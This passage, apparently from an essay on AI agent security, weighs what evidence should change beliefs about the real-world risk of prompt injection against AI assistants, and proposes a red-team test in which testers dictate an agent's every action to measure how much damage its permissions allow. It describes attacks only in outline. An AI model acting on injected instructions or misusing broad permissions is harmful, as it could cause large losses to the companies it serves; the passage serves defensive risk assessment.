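- Courts, insurers or investigators confirmed ten separate losses of more than $1 million, each of which required an AI-specific step.
- Random audits at several ordinary companies found *p* above the break-even point for a robust model.

A believer should give them much less weight if most of these happened over the same period, while companies continued to give agents more authority:

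- Investigators examined 3,000 breaches at organisations with agents and found no AI-specific attack, after practice cases had shown that they would recognise at least half. The upper bound would then be 0.2%.
- A thousand decoy mailboxes received plenty of ordinary phishing but no injection written for an AI assistant.
- Outside reviewers checked random samples of the messages that major assistants had read, including those the filters had passed, and found almost no successful attacks.
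- A large randomised trial found that customers with a new safeguard against injection lost as much money as those without it.

More published attacks on laboratory models should move neither side very far, nor should a survey that counts "AI-related breaches" without defining them.

Some believers worry mainly about a single disastrous attack, so evidence that attacks are rare wouldn't reassure them. A better test for them would assume that an attack on the model has already succeeded. A company could let testers choose every action its agent takes for a week, in a realistic copy of its systems, and see how much damage they could do with the agent's permissions. If the testers could never cause a loss of more than a few thousand dollars, a believer should stop worrying about that agent. If they could empty the company's accounts or shut down a power station, a sceptic should want its permissions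 reduced, even if nobody has ever attacked the agent.
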